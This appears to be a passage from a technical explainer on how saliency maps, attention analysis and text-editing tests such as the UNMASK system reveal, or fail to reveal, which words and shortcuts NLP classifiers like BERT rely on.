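| "never" masked | −2 |
| "fails" masked | −1 |
| Both masked | 2 |

The Shapley rule averages a word's effect with and without the other word, if the rest of the sentence stays in place. Adding "fails" raises the logit by 4 when "never" is there and lowers it by 4 when it isn't, so "fails" gets a score of 0. "Never" gets 1. A reader would conclude that "fails" didn't matter, although masking it changes the prediction to "negative". The missing part is the interaction between the words, which is the effect of having both minus the effects of having each alone:

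3 − (−2) − (−1) + 2 = 8

Testing every combination of words is impossible for a long text. Kang and colleagues mask words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which let them identify the few combinations with strong effects. Their method handles about 1,000 words or sentences, while earlier methods for finding interactions were limited to around 20. On long inputs, including film reviews classified by a fine-tuned DistilBERT, it predicted the model's output on masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. It fails if the output depends on very many combinations. With their settings, it also needs roughly 27,000 runs of the model for a 128-word text, compared with a few thousand for LIME.

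Sun instead looks for pairs by tracing the prediction back to the attention links between two words and averaging the results over the layers. This can show that "sits" and "laying" matter as a pair, which highlighting each word separately doesn't.

Numbers cause the same problem as negation. Eshuijs and colleagues show the maps for a negative review that contains "Rating: 4/10". Their method ranked "10" first, with a score of 0.869, while LIME's top word was "vampire". If "10" was the most important token, its meaning depended on the "4" before it, since "9/10" contains the same token. A moderator or developer who read the highlight literally would conclude that "10" by itself signals a negative review. Huang and Chan give an example of a negative review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Their method highlighted the whole phrase, while others tended to pick "positive" or words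 near it. Huang and Chan chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the others fail.

A map can't express word order either. When the order of two planted tokens determines the label, even a perfect map only highlights both.

An evaluator can detect a combination by masking two highlighted words separately and then together. If the joint effect is far from the sum of the separate effects, the individual scores are misleading. In the example, masking "never" lowers the model's output by 5 and masking "fails" lowers it by 4, but masking both lowers it by only 1.

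A classifier may choose a label because certain words are missing, but a saliency method still has to rank the tokens that are present. For example, a text without causal statements may lack words like "because". Kamp and colleagues found that saliency methods highlighted more function words and punctuation in these texts. If this happens mainly for one class, such as "normal" or "no attack", the classifier may be using that class as a default, and the highlights for it may be arbitrary.

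### Information that moves between tokens

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each of BERT's internal vectors, as a measure of how much the model mixes information between tokens. In the first three layers, the largest contributor to each vector was always the token at the same position. A different token was the largest contributor for 18% of the vectors by the sixth layer, and for 30% in the last two layers. A last-layer attention weight on a position therefore often applies to a vector to which another word contributed most.

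*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) extends the estimate to individual attention heads. It traces a head's output back to the previous layer's vectors and, separately, to the input tokens. If the first measure points to one word but the second points to several, the head's attention pattern is a poor guide to which words affect its output.

Punctuation often collects this information. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tests the role of commas in short stories about the moods of several characters. The researchers replaced internal vectors with others and measured how much worse the model did, keeping its attention pattern fixed so that it could not compensate by attending to other tokens. Replacing the vectors at the commas lowered performance by 37%, about as much as replacing those at the phrases before the commas (38%).

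The problem is greatest for attention maps, because they score internal positions. LIME and occlusion change the input words themselves, and gradients are taken with respect to the input embeddings, so these methods are less likely to assign a phrase's importance to the comma after it. This can still happen, because removing a comma can also disturb the place where the model would have gathered the phrase's information.

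A saliency map may therefore highlight a comma because the method favours punctuation, because the class is a default, or because the comma holds a summary of the previous phrase. To tell these apart, the evaluator can keep the comma and change the phrase. If the prediction changes and the highlight stays on the comma, the comma probably held a summary of the phrase. If the highlight stays on commas in texts of every kind, including those with shuffled labels, the method is the more likely cause.

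Developers can train a model to produce misleading attributions, so a saliency map that looks right does not prove what the model relies on.

### Finding shortcuts by editing texts

When a map highlights an odd word, developers often look for it in the training data. Finding that "never" is much more common in one class doesn't show that the classifier uses it. The classifier may rely on something else that occurs in the same texts, or it may process the sentences' meaning well enough to classify them without that word.

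Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system that tests the two claims separately. Its main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. The system works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of unlabelled pairs and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation word.
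2. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and the system merges duplicates. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. The system tests whether each pattern is linked to a label, first on one part of the data and then on another, and keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. It checks whether the classifier predicts the linked label too often when the pattern is there but the label is wrong.
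5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second model judges the label without being told what it should be.
6. The classifier reads both versions. The system counts the pattern as used if the probability of the linked label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

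Step 3 uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In MNLI, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, so the odds of contradiction for these pairs are 53 to 47, or 1.13. The odds ratio is 2.86, so the odds for the other pairs are about 0.39, which means about 28% of them are contradictions.

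Nine of the ten patterns passed the final step for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result for all three training seeds. The table shows some of them. The changes are in percentage points and appear to be those for BERT:

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Change after editing | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
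| Negation word in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in first, "no" or "none" in second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

The fourth row is the best evidence that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a pattern that correlates with the label. Both classifiers learned from the same data, so the pattern had the same correlation with the label in training. Removing the pattern clearly affected BERT (p = 0.0025) but had almost no effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

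Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point with the last row, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, but this case is weaker. The average change of 7.4 points is about as large as the change for negation words, which passed, but the test had only 27 distinct pairs for this pattern, compared with 421 for negation words. They acknowledge that the test had little power but still think the classifiers probably don't use the pattern. I think it's undecided whether they do.

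### What an edit can and can't show

UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, mostly lists of opinion words such as "superb", "excellent" and "worst". The patterns' odds ratios averaged about 5. Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test on a BERT classifier, and none passed. The average change was less than one percentage point.

BERT may still use "superb" as evidence of a positive review. The edits had to keep the label, so a positive review without "superb" still has to be positive in some other way. If the rewritten review calls the acting wonderful, a classifier that reads "superb" as praise should give the same prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava partly explain the result this way, since opinion words are what the task is about. The test shows that the classifier doesn't depend on those words as a shortcut, but it can't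 refute a map that highlights "superb" as evidence. The result also comes from only one model and one training seed.

To find out whether "superb" supported the prediction in this review, an evaluator needs to replace it with a word that changes the meaning, such as "dull", which should make the review negative. If the map gives "but" a high score, the evaluator can change it to "and", giving "The plot is thin and the acting is superb", which keeps both opinions. Both edits leave a normal sentence, so the classifier doesn't have to interpret a fragment, as it does in a sufficiency test.

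Editing can also give a wrong result, because the rewrite may change the correct label. A good classifier should then change its prediction too, and that change would be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut. A person who checked 100 of the accepted rewrites found that the correct label had not changed in 45 of 50 sentence pairs and 49 of 50 online comments. The errors were typically subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

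A rewrite also changes more than the pattern being tested. For example, removing shared words from two sentences brings in new vocabulary and may alter their length or style, and any of these could change the prediction. A useful control would be an edit of similar size that leaves the pattern in place. If that edit changes the prediction just as much, the pattern isn't the cause.

When a text contained several patterns, UNMASK normally removed them all at once, so the change it measured can overstate the effect of each one. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed this test for both classifiers. They included words for religion and race, and removing these lowered the probability of "toxic" by more than 40 points. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, interjections no longer passed for BERT (p = 0.068).

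Finally, the system can only test patterns that can be written as a line of code. A classifier could pass every test while relying on a shortcut that can't be seen in any single word, such as the topic of a comment or the style of its author.
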